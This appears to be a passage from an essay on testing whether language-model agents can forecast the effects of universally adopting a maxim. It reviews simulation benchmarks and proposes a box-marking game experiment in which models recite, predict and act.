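There is little evidence that language models can predict how universal adoption would affect an unfamiliar practice. According to *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), simulated agents reproduce conventions already present in their training data. This helps forecast behavior under those conventions, but universalizing a maxim often requires predicting what happens when a convention breaks down. *SocioVerse2* (2026) checks its simulated populations against classic models of segregation, traffic and flocking before using them for forecasts. These checks are sensible, but the classic models are famous, and their outcomes come from programmed rules instead of records of what people did.

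Language models can behave differently in a more familiar setting even when the mathematics stays the same. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where agents must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. Most models now lasted twelve months without the universalization sentence, including several that had emptied the lake almost immediately. Some agents proposed taking turns, which never came up in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the custom of rotating household chores, and that agents may also try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

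Tests on software environments give another reason for caution. *EnvSimBench* (2026) asked seven frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to simulate how an environment responds to actions. With reasoning switched on, the models tracked the environment's configuration correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time when an action left it unchanged, but only 19 to 25 percent of the time when the action changed it. A model with this weakness might make the same mistake as the designer who assumed that drivers would go on making way for sirens as they do now, although predicting a software environment is different from predicting lenders.

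### An experiment to separate the three abilities

A small change to GovSim would show whether agents check the prediction they receive. Researchers could state a false limit of 14 tons. If five agents each took that much from a full lake, the remaining 30 tons would grow back to only 60. An agent that worked out the consequences would see the mistake, so one that took 14 tons would be accepting the stated limit without checking it.

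A proper test of prediction requires a practice that no model has read about, and records of what people did. Suppose that in an online game, some players own boxes, each either full or empty, and can put a green marker on them. By custom, owners mark only full boxes. Other players spend 3 points to open a box and win 10 if it is full, and the owner earns a point each time someone opens her box. The maxim to test is "I will mark my box when it is empty, so that someone will open it."

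The researchers can create universal adoption by instructing every owner to follow this maxim, then record how many players open marked boxes over 20 rounds. If 80 percent of boxes are full, opening one earns 5 points on average, so players have good reason to keep opening them and the false marker still works. If only 20 percent are full, opening one loses a point on average, so players should stop. Real players may react more slowly or never stop entirely, so the researchers need the records to see what they do.

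Each model would then do three tasks:

- **Recite.** It gives a verdict on ordinary false promising, then on a version in which every lender holds gold worth more than the loan until the borrower repays. A model that still says lending would end is probably repeating Kant.
- **Predict.** It forecasts the share of players who open marked boxes in each round, before anyone publishes the records. The question doesn't mention Kant or morality, so the model can't choose its facts to fit a verdict. The researchers compare its error with that of human forecasters and of two simple rules, one that always predicts collapse and one that always predicts no change.
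- **Act.** It plays an owner with an empty box, under instructions to act only on maxims that would still achieve their purpose if everyone adopted them. It sees either no forecast, its own forecast or the real records.

If real players did stop opening boxes in the game where few are full, an agent that follows its instructions should leave its box unmarked in that game. An agent that does this when it sees the records, but marks the box when it relies on its own forecast, is predicting badly. Better forecasts will not help an agent that marks the box even after seeing the records.
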